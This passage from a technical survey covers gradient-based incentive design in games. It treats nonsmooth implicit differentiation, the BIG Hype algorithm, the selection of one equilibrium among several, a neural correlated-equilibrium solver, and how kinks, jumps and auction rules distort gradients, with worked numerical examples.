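μ|z − z′|² ≤ (F(z′, λ′) − F(z′, λ))·(z − z′),

so the distance between the equilibria is at most |F(z′, λ′) − F(z′, λ)|/μ. In the fishing ground, μ is 1 and a unit of toll on agent 2 changes F by 1, so the equilibrium moves by at most 1 per unit of toll. Below a toll of 6 it actually moves by 0.75.

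### Derivatives at a kink

A function is locally Lipschitz if, near any given point, its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. By the bound above, the equilibrium is locally Lipschitz in λ whenever F is. Rademacher's theorem says that a locally Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so a toll drawn at random from an interval is almost certainly not at a kink. Gradient steps still need separate justification, because they may converge to a kink, where the ordinary chain rule can fail.

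The Clarke Jacobian replaces the missing derivative with a set that contains the limits of the derivatives at nearby points and everything between those limits. At a toll of 6, the nearby derivatives of (x1, x2) are (1/3, −2/3) and (0, 0), so the set is the line segment joining them. For the loss x2 + t/3, the set of slopes runs from −1/3 to 1/3. This set contains zero, so the toll of 6 counts as a critical point.

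Clarke Jacobians don't combine like ordinary derivatives, however. Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*, use an example that contains the expression

max(−z, 0) + z − max(z, 0),

which equals 0 for every z. At z = 0, each maximum has a Clarke set of slopes one unit wide, and adding the sets gives every number from −1 to 1, although the true slope is 0. Software that takes the slope of max(z, 0) at zero to be 0 computes a slope of 1.

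In 2020, Bolte and Pauwels introduced a looser kind of derivative, the conservative Jacobian. It assigns a set of matrices to each point so that, along any path, every matrix in the set gives the correct rate of change at almost every moment. The false slope of 1 at z = 0 is allowed, because a path either passes through 0 in an instant or rests there, and at rest the slope is multiplied by a speed of zero. Conservative Jacobians do obey the chain rule, and for programs built from the usual functions, the output of backpropagation always belongs to one.

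Bolte and colleagues extend the implicit function theorem to these sets. The equilibrium condition can be written as E(λ, z) = 0, where each element of E's conservative Jacobian consists of a matrix M for λ and a matrix N for z. If every N is invertible, the matrices −N^(−1)·M form a conservative Jacobian of the equilibrium.

For the toll on agent 2, let E = z − P(z − F/2). At a toll of 6, the only ambiguous number is q, the slope of agent 2's projection, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The matrices are

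N = [[1, 1/2], [q/2, 1]] and M = (0, q/2).

The determinant of N is 1 − q/4, which is never below 3/4, so the theorem applies. The sensitivities are q/(4 − q) for agent 1 and −2q/(4 − q) for agent 2. Setting q = 1 gives the slopes just below the kink, which are 1/3 and −2/3. Setting q = 0 gives the slopes above it, which are both 0. Software can use any q between 0 and 1.

Bolte and colleagues also prove a convergence result for stochastic gradient descent with such derivatives. It applies to definable functions, a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and their combinations. The step sizes must have an infinite sum and shrink faster than 1/log k, where k is the iteration number, and the iterates must stay bounded. Then, for almost every starting point and scale of the steps, every limit point is critical in Clarke's sense.

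Two of their experiments show what happens without invertibility. In one, an agent picks a between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 5 to maximise (a + b)(y − 3x + 2), and the planner sets x and y to minimise (x − a)² + 4(y − b)². The agent picks (3, 5) when y − 3x + 2 is positive and (0, 0) when it is negative. While the agent picks (3, 5), the planner moves towards x = 3 and y = 5. But y − 3x + 2 equals −2 there, so the agent switches to (0, 0) before the planner arrives. The planner then moves towards (0, 0), where y − 3x + 2 equals 2, and the agent switches back. The steps settle into a permanent loop with no critical point on it. Both payoffs are polynomials, and the response jumps only because the agent is indifferent when y − 3x + 2 is zero.

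In the other experiment, the response is unique and smooth, but the computer finds it by minimising a fourth power, whose second derivative vanishes at the solution. The planner's problem is equivalent to an ordinary quadratic, yet the computed gradients followed a chaotic path. A smooth response therefore does not guarantee reliable gradients if the equation that defines it has a matrix without an inverse.

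### BIG Hype

Grontas and colleagues build an algorithm for incentive design on this theory. It is called BIG Hype, for "best intervention in games using hypergradient descent". One round works as follows:

1. The planner announces an incentive λ.
2. The agents take projection steps until they are close enough to equilibrium to be in the right region of the projection.
3. They keep taking these steps and also update their sensitivities by the rule S ← A·S + B, where A and B are the derivatives of the projection step at their latest actions. They stop when the errors in both are below a tolerance.
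4. The planner computes the hypergradient from the actions and sensitivities, takes a step, and projects the result onto the set of allowed incentives.

The rule for S is nearly the recursion of unrolled differentiation, but S carries over between rounds instead of restarting at zero. The agents wait until step 3 to update S because A and B are misleading in the wrong region. This happened in the first step of the earlier unrolled run, where the projection held agent 2 at zero although it fishes in equilibrium.

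Each agent computes its own rows of S, so it doesn't have to reveal its costs and constraints to the planner. If the agents affect one another only through a total, such as total demand, the planner can broadcast the sensitivity of that total. The work per agent then doesn't grow with the number of agents.

The general convergence theorem assumes strong monotonicity and three further conditions:

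- The planner's step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.
- The tolerances shrink fast enough that the products of step size and tolerance have a finite sum, and that the agents eventually always finish in a correct region.
- The incentives land on a kink at most finitely many times.

The planner's loss then converges, and every limit point of the incentives is a critical point. In linear-quadratic games, where costs are quadratic and constraints linear, the condition on kinks is unnecessary. A and B are constant within each region, so the agents can hold them fixed, and S converges to an element of the conservative Jacobian even at a kink. If the constraints are all equalities, the equilibrium is a linear function of λ plus a constant and has no kinks. One step per round is then enough, and the algorithm finds the best incentive if the planner's loss is convex.

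A critical point can still be a bad incentive. If the planner wants revenue from agent 2, a toll of 8 satisfies the theorem's conclusion but raises nothing. A toll of 6, where the slopes range from −4 to 0, also satisfies it. Grontas and colleagues acknowledge that even local maxima of the loss can be critical points, and conjecture that errors in the computed hypergradient help the algorithm avoid them. Errors are unlikely to move the planner away from a toll of 8, where the computed sensitivities soon become zero as well.

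BIG Hype was tested on a simulated electricity market. A distributor sets prices for each period of the next day to maximise revenue, and buildings with batteries decide when to buy power. The distributor chooses the base price and how steeply the price rises with total demand, and also divides the grid's capacity among the buildings. BIG Hype was compared with a commercial mixed-integer solver applied to the version of the problem with 0-or-1 variables.

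| Buildings | Periods | Mixed-integer solver | BIG Hype on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 hours, best result | 5 seconds, 0.1% worse |
| 1 | 24 | 6 hours, 0.4% worse | 14 seconds, best result |
| 2 | 24 | 6 hours, 31% worse | 12 seconds, best result |

With one building, the two methods agree closely, which suggests that BIG Hype did not get stuck at a bad critical point. With two buildings, the solver ran out of time with a poor solution, so the comparison doesn't show how far BIG Hype's result is from the best possible one. In further runs, computing time per step stayed about constant up to 100 buildings. With nine buildings, loose tolerances made revenue oscillate but reduced the agents' total number of steps.

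### When an equilibrium disappears

BIG Hype requires a unique equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two agents each choose between two technical standards, A and B. If both choose A they get 1 each, if both choose B they get 2 each, and if their choices differ they get nothing. The planner pays a subsidy s to any agent that chooses A.

Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the agents choose A. Agent 1's expected payoff is

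p1(p2 + s) + (1 − p1)·2(1 − p2),

which is a polynomial, so it has no kinks or jumps. Its slope with respect to p1 is 3p2 + s − 2. For a subsidy between 0 and 2 there are three equilibria. Both agents can choose A, both can choose B, or both can randomise so that the slope is zero, which requires each to choose A with probability (2 − s)/3.

| Subsidy | Payoff when both choose A | Payoff when both choose B | Probability of A in the mixed equilibrium |
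|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 (same as both choosing B) |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | not an equilibrium | none |

The two matching equilibria have a sensitivity of 0, since a small change in the subsidy doesn't change anyone's choice. In the mixed equilibrium, the subsidy makes A less likely, with a slope of −1/3. The slope is negative because the subsidy makes A more attractive, so each agent stays indifferent only if the other chooses A less often. The implicit formula gives this slope without breaking down, because the Jacobian, [[0, −3], [−3, 0]], is invertible.

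A planner that wants to promote A would be wrong to cut the subsidy on this evidence. If each agent's probability of choosing A is slightly above (2 − s)/3, both strictly prefer A and move towards it. If it is slightly below, both move towards B. The mixed equilibrium is therefore the threshold between ending up with both agents choosing A and ending up with both choosing B, and a larger subsidy lowers it. Agents who start at a probability of 1/2 end up at B if the subsidy is below 0.5 and at A if it is above.

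At a subsidy of 2, the mixed equilibrium merges with the one at B, and above 2 both disappear, so agents who had settled on B jump to A. The planner can't predict this jump from its gradient, because the sensitivity at B is 0 at every subsidy below 2. Suppose the planner values agreement on A at 10 and bears the cost of the subsidy. While the agents choose B, it gets nothing and pays nothing at any subsidy below 2, so its gradient is zero and gradient steps leave the subsidy unchanged. Just above 2, the agents switch to A and the planner nets almost 6. Each unit of subsidy then costs it 2, so gradient steps lower the subsidy to zero. The agents stay at A, and the planner ends up with 10. A temporary subsidy above 2 would therefore solve the planner's problem, but gradient steps that start from zero with the agents at B would never reach it.

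In the fishing ground, a multiplier also falls to zero as the toll on agent 2 drops to 6, but the equilibrium persists. Agent 2 starts to fish a little but soon stops expanding, because each unit it takes lowers the value of the next. In the game of standards, one agent's move towards A makes A more attractive to the other, so both keep moving until they have switched. The Jacobian reflects this difference, with eigenvalues of 1 and 3 in the fishing ground and 3 and −3 in the game of standards, which isn't monotone.

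Games at the exact point of an abrupt change like this are rare. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost every game with finitely many actions has a finite, odd number of equilibria, each of which varies smoothly with small changes in the payoffs. The game of standards has three equilibria when the subsidy is below 2, one when it is above 2, and an even number only at exactly 2, but a planner that gradually raises the subsidy from 0 to 3 has to pass through that point.

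### Which equilibrium should the planner assume?

Below a subsidy of 2, each of the three equilibria has a derivative, although Li and colleagues describe a unique equilibrium as a requirement for differentiability. The planner doesn't know which of the three applies. An optimistic planner assumes the one it likes best, so it offers no subsidy and expects 10. If the agents have settled on B, it gets nothing. A pessimistic planner pays slightly more than 2 per agent and secures almost 6. It has no exact best choice, because at exactly 2 the agents may still choose B. Neither planner considers a temporary subsidy, because neither takes into account where the agents start.

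Wang and colleagues prove that if the agents reach an equilibrium at random, the planner's loss from using either the optimistic or the pessimistic convention can be unlimited. Even if rational agents break ties predictably, the outcome may match neither convention. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) finds such outcomes among subgame perfect equilibria, in which every player's choice is optimal at every stage of the game. For example, suppose a single agent has to break a tie after either of the planner's first two options. Depending on how it does so, the first option gives the planner 10 or 0 and the second gives 8 or 1. A third option always gives 3. An optimistic planner picks the first option and a pessimistic one picks the third. But if the agent would break the tie against the planner after the first option and in its favour after the second, the planner's best choice is the second,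 which yields 8.

*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* raises another objection to both conventions. They suit a planner that solves the whole problem in advance, but a planner that adjusts its incentive in response to what it observes has to work with the equilibrium the agents actually reach. The paper's remedy is for the planner to influence which equilibrium they reach, which is possible when F is monotone and the equilibria form a convex set. Suppose two farms share a pump and each has a cost of ½(x1 + x2 − 12)², so that both want it to run for 12 hours in total. Any split of the 12 hours is an equilibrium. If the planner adds a small charge of ½βx_i² to each farm's cost, the only equilibrium is 12/(2 + β) hours each, which is 5.71 hours for β = 0.1 and 5.97 for β = 0.01. As β goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches the even split of 6 hours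 each, and charges of a different form can select other splits.

When the planner differentiates, it must also account for how its decision affects which equilibrium is selected. In the paper's example, a planner that observed the selected equilibrium but ignored this effect converged to a point that wasn't stationary. The method can't choose between isolated equilibria such as the two standards, because a game with multiple isolated equilibria isn't monotone.

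*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out when the optimistic planner's objective has a derivative if a single optimising agent has many equally good responses. The responses need not be unique as long as exactly one of them is best for the planner. A tie can cause a kink. Suppose the agent is indifferent between all points on the unit circle, and the planner's loss is λx1 + x2². On the circle this equals λx1 + 1 − x1², which is lowest at (−1, 0) or (1, 0). The planner's lowest loss is therefore −|λ|, which has a kink at λ = 0, where the two points tie. The paper gives a similar example in which infinitely many kinks accumulate near one point, although every function in the problem is smooth.

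Where there is no tie, the implicit formula works with a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that ignores the directions in which the agent is indifferent. The algorithm draws N responses that are close to optimal for the agent, keeps the one that is best for the planner, and applies the formula to it. If the set of optimal responses has k dimensions, the part of the squared error that depends on N shrinks like N^(−1/k), so when k is ten, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many draws. The theory requires all the agent's local optima to form one connected set. The main application is choosing how to weight sources of training data for language models, where many models fit the data equally well. *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness* (2026) also studies solutions that need not be unique, using conservative gradients.

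### Deep Incentive Design

Thoma and colleagues replace Nash equilibria with correlated ones partly because parts of the set of Nash equilibria can vanish or appear as the incentive changes. Their method, Deep Incentive Design, uses an approximate version. The coordinator draws a joint action a from a distribution σ and recommends to each player its own part. The distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action u and every alternative v,

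Σ σ(u, a_−i)·[G_i(v, a_−i) − G_i(u, a_−i)] ≤ ε,

where G_i is player i's payoff and the sum runs over the other players' actions, a_−i. A coarse correlated equilibrium only has to deter players from committing to an alternative before they hear the recommendation. From the convex set of such equilibria, Thoma and colleagues select the member with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread distribution, with ε set to 0.01. For any positive ε this member is a locally Lipschitz function of the payoffs, and by Rademacher's theorem it is differentiable almost everywhere.

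In the game of standards, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium with ε = 0.01 gives these probabilities:

| Subsidy for A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.05 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that an agent chooses A | 55% | 50% | 45% | 41% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

With ε = 0, the probability would jump from 50% to 100% as the subsidy passes 2. The positive ε turns this jump into a steep but continuous rise. But up to a subsidy of about 1.5, a larger subsidy still makes A less likely, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so a planner that promotes A and starts at zero subsidy gets a gradient with the wrong sign. Choosing maximum entropy makes the response differentiable, but whether the derivative is useful depends on whether the agents behave that way. Thoma and colleagues argue that the choice is at least cautious. In contract design, for example, the planner's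 payoff is linear in σ and is highest at a corner of the set, whereas the maximum-entropy member tends towards the middle.

Differentiating this equilibrium exactly requires solving a convex program for every game, which is slow for large games, so a neural network is trained to approximate it. This solver network takes the payoffs of a two-player game with 2 to 16 actions per player and outputs an approximate maximum-entropy equilibrium. It learns from randomly drawn games by minimising the dual of the convex program, so it needs no solved examples. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network, the generator, learns to design incentives. The generator takes a problem and outputs payments or payoffs, the solver network predicts the equilibrium, and backpropagation through the solver network gives the gradient for the generator's weights. One trained generator handles all problems of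 a given type without further optimisation.

There are three tasks:

- In contract design, the planner can't see what the agents do and pays each of them according to the outcome. The payments can't be negative.
- In the inverse equilibrium problem, the generator invents payoffs whose equilibrium matches a given target distribution.
- In machine scheduling, two players each send a job to one of several machines, and the planner taxes their choices to reduce the time at which the busiest machine finishes.

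Thoma and colleagues evaluated the same incentives twice, first with the equilibrium that the solver network predicted and then with one from an exact solver.

| Task and measure | Kind of equilibrium | Solver network | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: planner's gain (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Inverse problem: divergence from target (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
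| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 |

The incentives still help on average under the exact solver, but most of the apparent gain from contracts disappears for correlated equilibria. The share of contracts that leave the planner no worse off than paying nothing falls from 79% to 52%. The results hold up better in the inverse problem, where the worst divergence from the target in the table is less than half the 0.400 for a uniform distribution.

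Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may be exploiting the solver network's errors. Training rewards incentives whose predicted equilibrium is good for the planner, whether or not the prediction is accurate. The exact solver gives a worse result in all six comparisons, which supports this explanation, because errors unrelated to the planner's objective would sometimes make the result look worse than it is. A more direct test would compare the solver network's errors on the generator's games with its errors on randomly drawn games.

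A local search that started from the generator's contracts and used the exact solver found better contracts nearby, raising the planner's gain from 0.05 to 0.29 for correlated equilibria and from 0.20 to 0.52 for coarse correlated equilibria. Thoma and colleagues propose to keep training the solver network on the games the generator produces, so that the network learns to correct the errors the generator exploits. Until then, a planner can use the network to find candidate incentives quickly but should check each one with an exact solver before adopting it.

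## What breaks when the agents' rewards contain discrete rules?

Many payoffs depend on rules with a cutoff. For example, a salesperson earns a bonus for reaching a target, the highest bidder wins an auction, and a tax rate changes at a fixed income. These rules make an agent's payoff bend or jump as its action changes. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that Li and colleagues leave out such rules. The VI method assumes that each agent's total payoff is continuous and differentiable in the joint strategy, which "does not hold in general" when rewards combine discrete rules. Yang and colleagues therefore differentiate through the learning steps of simulated agents instead.

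They describe the assumption correctly but, if anything, understate it. Li and colleagues require F, which already consists of first derivatives of the payoffs, to be continuously differentiable. But not every discrete rule violates the assumption, and some violations do little harm.

### Smooth in what?

A payoff can be smooth in the agent's own action, smooth in the incentive, or smooth only on average over chance events. None of these properties guarantees the others.

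The bracketed income tax in one of Yang and colleagues' simulations has a kink in the agent's action but is smooth in the incentive. The tax is the sum of each bracket's rate times the part of the income that falls in that bracket. If the rate is 10% up to an income of 10 and 40% above that, someone who earns 15 pays 1 + 2 = 3. Each percentage point added to the upper rate raises this bill by 0.05, whatever the rate already is, so the tax is linear in the rates. As a function of income, it has a kink at 10, where its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.4. It also has a kink in the threshold, because a slight increase in the threshold lowers the tax on an income of 15 but not on an income of 8. Yang and colleagues assume only that rewards are differentiable in the incentive, which holds here because their planner sets the rates and leaves the thresholds fixed.

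An agent's income can respond unsmoothly to tax rates even when the tax it owes is linear in those rates. Suppose an agent with skill n bears an effort cost of z²/(2n) when it earns z, so that under a single tax rate τ it would earn n(1 − τ). Now suppose the rate is 0.1 on income up to 10 and 0.4 on income above 10. An agent with n = 15 would earn 13.5 if the lower rate applied to all its income and 9 if the upper rate did, so it earns exactly 10. If the planner cuts the upper rate, the agent's income stays at 10 until the rate reaches 1/3, then rises with further cuts.

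Randomising can remove a jump altogether. In Escape Room, another of Yang and colleagues' test games, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, which costs each of them 1. Take a one-round version with two agents who pull with probabilities p1 and p2 and receive a payment s for pulling. Agent 1's expected payoff is

p1(s − 1) + 10(1 − p1)p2,

which is a polynomial, although the reward for leaving is all or nothing. The objection therefore doesn't apply to games with finitely many actions if a strategy is a list of probabilities. It does apply when agents choose a number, such as an effort, a price or a bid.

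### Kinks and set-valued inequalities

If costs are convex, kinks are manageable. In Shanbhag's extension of the VI, F takes a range of slopes at each kink, so F(z) becomes a set of vectors. A point z* solves this set-valued VI if F(z*) contains some vector w with

w·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in Z.

As with smooth convex costs, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Suppose the planner of the fishing ground lets each agent take 3 units free and charges a toll t on every further unit. When both agents take 3 units, the slope of each agent's cost is 2·3 + 3 − 12 = −3 just below 3 units and −3 + t just above. The range between these slopes contains 0 whenever t is at least 3, so (3, 3) is the equilibrium for any such toll. For a smaller toll, each agent takes (12 − t)/3 units, as before. Welfare reaches its maximum of 36 at a toll of 3 and stays there at any higher toll, so the planner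 doesn't need to set the toll exactly. An ordinary toll of 6 on every unit would reduce welfare to 32.

The kink doesn't affect uniqueness either. The slope of a convex toll schedule never decreases, so adding the schedule to the agents' costs can't reduce (F(y) − F(z))·(y − z), and F is still strongly monotone with μ = 1.

The projection method needs one change, known as a proximal step. The agent first takes an ordinary step on the smooth part of its cost, which leads to some y. It then picks the x that minimises r times the toll bill plus half the squared distance from x to y. With r = 1/2 and a toll of 5, the rule is:

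- If y is below 3, keep it.
- If y is between 3 and 5.5, move to 3.
- If y is above 5.5, subtract 2.5.

From (4, 4), the agents move to (3, 3) in one step and stay there. Each branch of the rule has an ordinary derivative with respect to the toll, so implicit and unrolled differentiation both work away from the boundaries between branches.

The schedule has to be convex, meaning that rates must rise with income. Suppose the tax is 40% up to an income of 10 and 10% above it. An agent with skill 13.33 does equally well earning 8 or 12, with a payoff of 2.4 after tax and effort. A slightly more skilled agent earns about 12 and pays about 4.2 in tax, while a slightly less skilled one earns about 8 and pays about 3.2. A tiny change in a rate can therefore move this agent's tax bill by about 1. The set-valued VI has solutions at 8, 10 and 12, although 10 gives a payoff of only 2.25. Schedules like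 this can easily arise when a planner is free to choose the rates. Yang and colleagues' planner found schedules that taxed the lowest bracket much more heavily than US federal rates do, and the next bracket relatively lightly.

### A bonus for reaching a target

A jump does more damage than a kink. Suppose an agent chooses an effort x between 0 and 2, and its payoff is

−x²/2 + B if x is at least 1, and −x²/2 otherwise.

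Only two effort levels make sense. Zero effort gives a payoff of 0, and an effort of 1, just enough for the bonus, gives B − 1/2. So the agent chooses zero effort if B is below 1/2 and an effort of 1 if B is above 1/2.

The derivative of the agent's cost is x at every effort except 1, where the cost jumps, so the bonus doesn't appear in the derivative. A VI with F(x) = x has one solution, x = 0, whatever B is. Because F is smooth and strongly monotone, the planner can't tell from the calculation that the answer is wrong. With a bonus of 0.9, for example, the projection method with r = 1/2 goes from an effort of 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. It skips the target effort of 1, which would give the agent a payoff of 0.4, and converges to an effort of 0, where the payoff is 0.

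The method has solved the game as if there were no bonus. The bonus, B, makes the payoff jump, and the derivatives on either side don't include that jump. Integrating the derivative from an effort of 0.9 to 1.1 gives −0.2, but the payoff changes by B − 0.2.

Checking small changes in effort directly doesn't solve the problem. For any positive bonus, an effort of 1 is better than every effort close to it, even if the bonus is only 0.1 and the agent would rather do nothing. Finding the switch at B = 1/2 requires comparing the agent's payoffs at efforts 0 and 1.

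A planner that observes the agent's real choices still gets no useful gradient. If it cares only about effort, its gradient is 0 at every B except 1/2, where it doesn't exist. Now suppose the planner values each unit of effort at 1 and pays the bonus itself. Its payoff is 0 when B is below 1/2 and 1 − B when B is above 1/2, so the slope is 0 below and −1 above. If it starts at 0.75 with a step size of 0.1, the bonus falls to 0.65, 0.55 and then 0.45, where the agent stops working and the planner's payoff and gradient are both 0. A bonus just above 1/2 would have given the planner a payoff of almost 1/2.

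A licence fee has the same effect in a game with several agents. Suppose the fishing ground has no toll, each agent that fishes at all pays a fee K, and the planner refunds the revenue.

| Licence fee | Equilibria (x1, x2) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | (4, 4) | 32 |
| 9 to 16 | (4, 4), (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 32 or 36 |
| 16 to 36 | (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 36 |
| Above 36 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When both agents fish, each earns 16 before the fee, so both can stay only if the fee is at most 16. An agent fishing alone takes 6 units and earns 36 before the fee. A second agent joining it could earn at most 9, so it stays out if the fee is above 9. A fee of 20 therefore leaves one agent fishing, which achieves the best possible welfare. But the fee doesn't change the slope of either agent's payoff at any positive amount of fishing, so a VI built from these slopes gives (4, 4) at every fee.

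### Why average slopes can have the wrong sign

Uncertainty can smooth out a jump. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to a bidder, whose only rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 0.5. A bid of b in this range wins with probability 2b, so the expected payoff is

2b(0.8 − b),

which is smooth and has slope 1.6 − 4b. At a bid of 0.3, the slope is +0.4, so the bidder should bid more. The best bid is 0.4.

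In any single auction, the rival's bid is a fixed number. A bidder that values the item at 0.8 and bids b receives 0.8 − b if it wins and 0 if it loses. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023) point out in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* that the slope of this realised payoff is −1 after a win and 0 after a loss, so a bidder that follows it never raises its bid. At a bid of 0.3, the bidder wins 60% of the time and the average slope is −0.6, even though a slightly higher bid would increase its expected payoff.

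To find the missing part, write the expected payoff as an integral over the rival's bid y, which has density 2:

∫ from 0 to b of 2(0.8 − b) dy.

The bid b appears in both the integrand and the upper limit of the integral. Differentiating the integrand gives −2b, or −0.6, which is the average of the realised slopes. Differentiating with respect to the upper limit gives the boundary term 2(0.8 − b), or 1.0, which is the density of rival bids at b multiplied by the gain from winning. The two terms add up to the correct slope of 0.4.

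Counting auctions gives the same result. If the bidder raises its bid from 0.30 to 0.31 in 1,000 auctions, it pays 0.01 more in each of the 600 it was already winning, which costs 6. It also wins about 20 more auctions, each worth 0.49, which brings in 9.8, so its total payoff rises by 3.8. The realised slopes include the cost of 6 but omit the gain of 9.8 from the new wins.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Average realised slope | Boundary term | True slope |
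|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.140 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.240 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.300 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.320 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 90% | 0.315 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The average realised slope is negative at every positive bid, so a bidder that follows it keeps lowering its bid. With a step size of 0.1, each step cuts the bid by a fifth, so a bid of 0.3 falls to about 0.03 after ten steps. More data wouldn't remove the error, because it is a bias. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues write in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* that standard backpropagation from realised payoffs would lead every bidder to always bid zero. That isn't an equilibrium, since anyone could then win with a tiny bid. If two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium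 and the seller earns 1/3 on average, but a seller that trusted the realised slopes would expect to earn nothing. Bichler and colleagues avoid the problem by randomly perturbing the bidding strategies, and Kohring and colleagues avoid it by smoothing the auction's rules.

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the rival's bid, the boundary term is the entire slope of the expected payoff. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so the slope of its realised payoff is 0 whether it wins or loses. The expected payoff still has a slope of 2(0.8 − b), which correctly leads the bidder to bid its value, 0.8.

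Kohring and colleagues state when the slope of an average equals the average of the slopes. Three conditions are sufficient for this to hold at almost every action:

1. The payoff has a finite expected value at almost every action.
2. For almost every random draw, the payoff is absolutely continuous in the action, meaning that its change between any two actions equals the integral of its derivative.
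3. The average size of the derivative, integrated over any bounded interval of actions, is finite.

The auction violates the second condition because the payoff jumps when the bid passes the rival's, but kinks satisfy it. Suppose an agent aims to earn 11 under the 10% and 40% tax brackets, but chance changes its income by an amount uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. Its income exceeds the bracket threshold of 10 three-quarters of the time, so the average marginal rate is 0.25·0.1 + 0.75·0.4 = 0.325, which equals the slope of the expected tax.

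Even the expected payoff isn't always smooth, because a rival may make the same bid over a range of values. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rival bids 0.25 for every value between 0.25 and 0.75, it bids exactly 0.25 half the time. A bidder with a value of 0.8 then gains 0.275 on average by bidding just above 0.25 instead of just below. Bichler and colleagues argue that the expected payoff is smooth if values have a continuous distribution and rivals' bids vary continuously with their values, but a continuous bidding rule can still have a flat stretch like this one. Kohring and colleagues exclude such cases from their error bounds by assuming that bids strictly increase with values.

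A planner facing a large population can make the bidder's mistake itself. Suppose many agents face the bonus from the previous example but differ in how hard they find the work, so that the cost of effort is cx²/2 with c spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. An agent earns the bonus if B is at least c/2. For B between 0.25 and 0.75, the share that does so is 2B − 0.5, which rises smoothly. The planner's average gain per agent is

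(1 − B)(2B − 0.5),

which has a slope of +0.5 at B = 0.5 and peaks at B = 0.625. But a small increase in B changes almost no individual agent's effort. Half the agents already earn the bonus at B = 0.5 and would simply cost more, so the average of the individual slopes is −0.5. The missing boundary term is 1, the rate at which agents switch (2 per unit of bonus) times the planner's gain from each of them (0.5). A planner that averaged the individual slopes would cut the bonus until nobody worked for it.

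### Does an equilibrium still exist?

If payoffs jump, an equilibrium may not exist, because the existence proof from Brouwer's theorem relies on continuity. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, describes an example that Maurice Sion published in 1958. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 by picking 0 when player 2 picks at most 1/2, or by picking 1 when player 2 picks more than 1/2. Otherwise both get 0. For any pair of numbers, one player would gain by switching, so no pair is an equilibrium. Yet the slopes of the payoffs are 0 wherever they exist, so every pair solves a VI built from those slopes. The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise, for example if each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability.

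In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved that an equilibrium without randomising exists under weaker conditions than continuous payoffs. The action sets must be closed, bounded and convex, and each payoff must be quasiconcave in the agent's own action, meaning that it never falls and then rises again between two actions. A payoff also may not drop when actions reach a limit, and an agent's best achievable payoff must vary continuously with the others' actions. The bonus game isn't quasiconcave, because the agent's payoff falls as effort rises from 0 and then jumps up at 1. An optimal choice still exists because the agent gets the bonus at exactly 1. If the rule required more than 1, an agent offered a bonus above 1/2 would want the smallest effort greater than 1, which doesn't exist.

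Price competition violates the condition on sudden drops. Suppose two shops have no production costs and one customer buys from the cheaper shop, choosing at random if the prices are equal. A shop that slightly undercuts its rival makes the sale, but if it raises its price to match, it loses the sale half the time. Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, handles such games with a condition called better-reply security. The condition applies to any combination of actions that isn't an equilibrium, and to any payoffs that the agents approach as their actions approach that combination. Some agent must have an action that gives it strictly more than its limiting payoff, even if the others change their actions slightly. If both shops charge 1, for example, at least one of them has a limiting payoff of at most 1/2 and can secure almost 1 by cutting its price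 slightly. Better-reply security guarantees an equilibrium if the action sets are closed, bounded and convex and the payoffs are quasiconcave.

First-price auctions can satisfy better-reply security even when every bidder's payoff drops at the same time. In Reny's example, two bidders have values spread evenly between 1 and 3. Each bids slightly less than 1 if its value is below 2, and 1 otherwise. As the lower bid rises towards 1, each bidder's average payoff approaches 5/8, but once both always bid 1, they tie and the average payoff drops to 1/2. A bidder that always bid 9/8 instead would average at least 3/4, even if its rival changed its strategy a little. Better-reply security holds for a large class of first-price auctions, so these auctions have an equilibrium, though possibly one with randomised bids.

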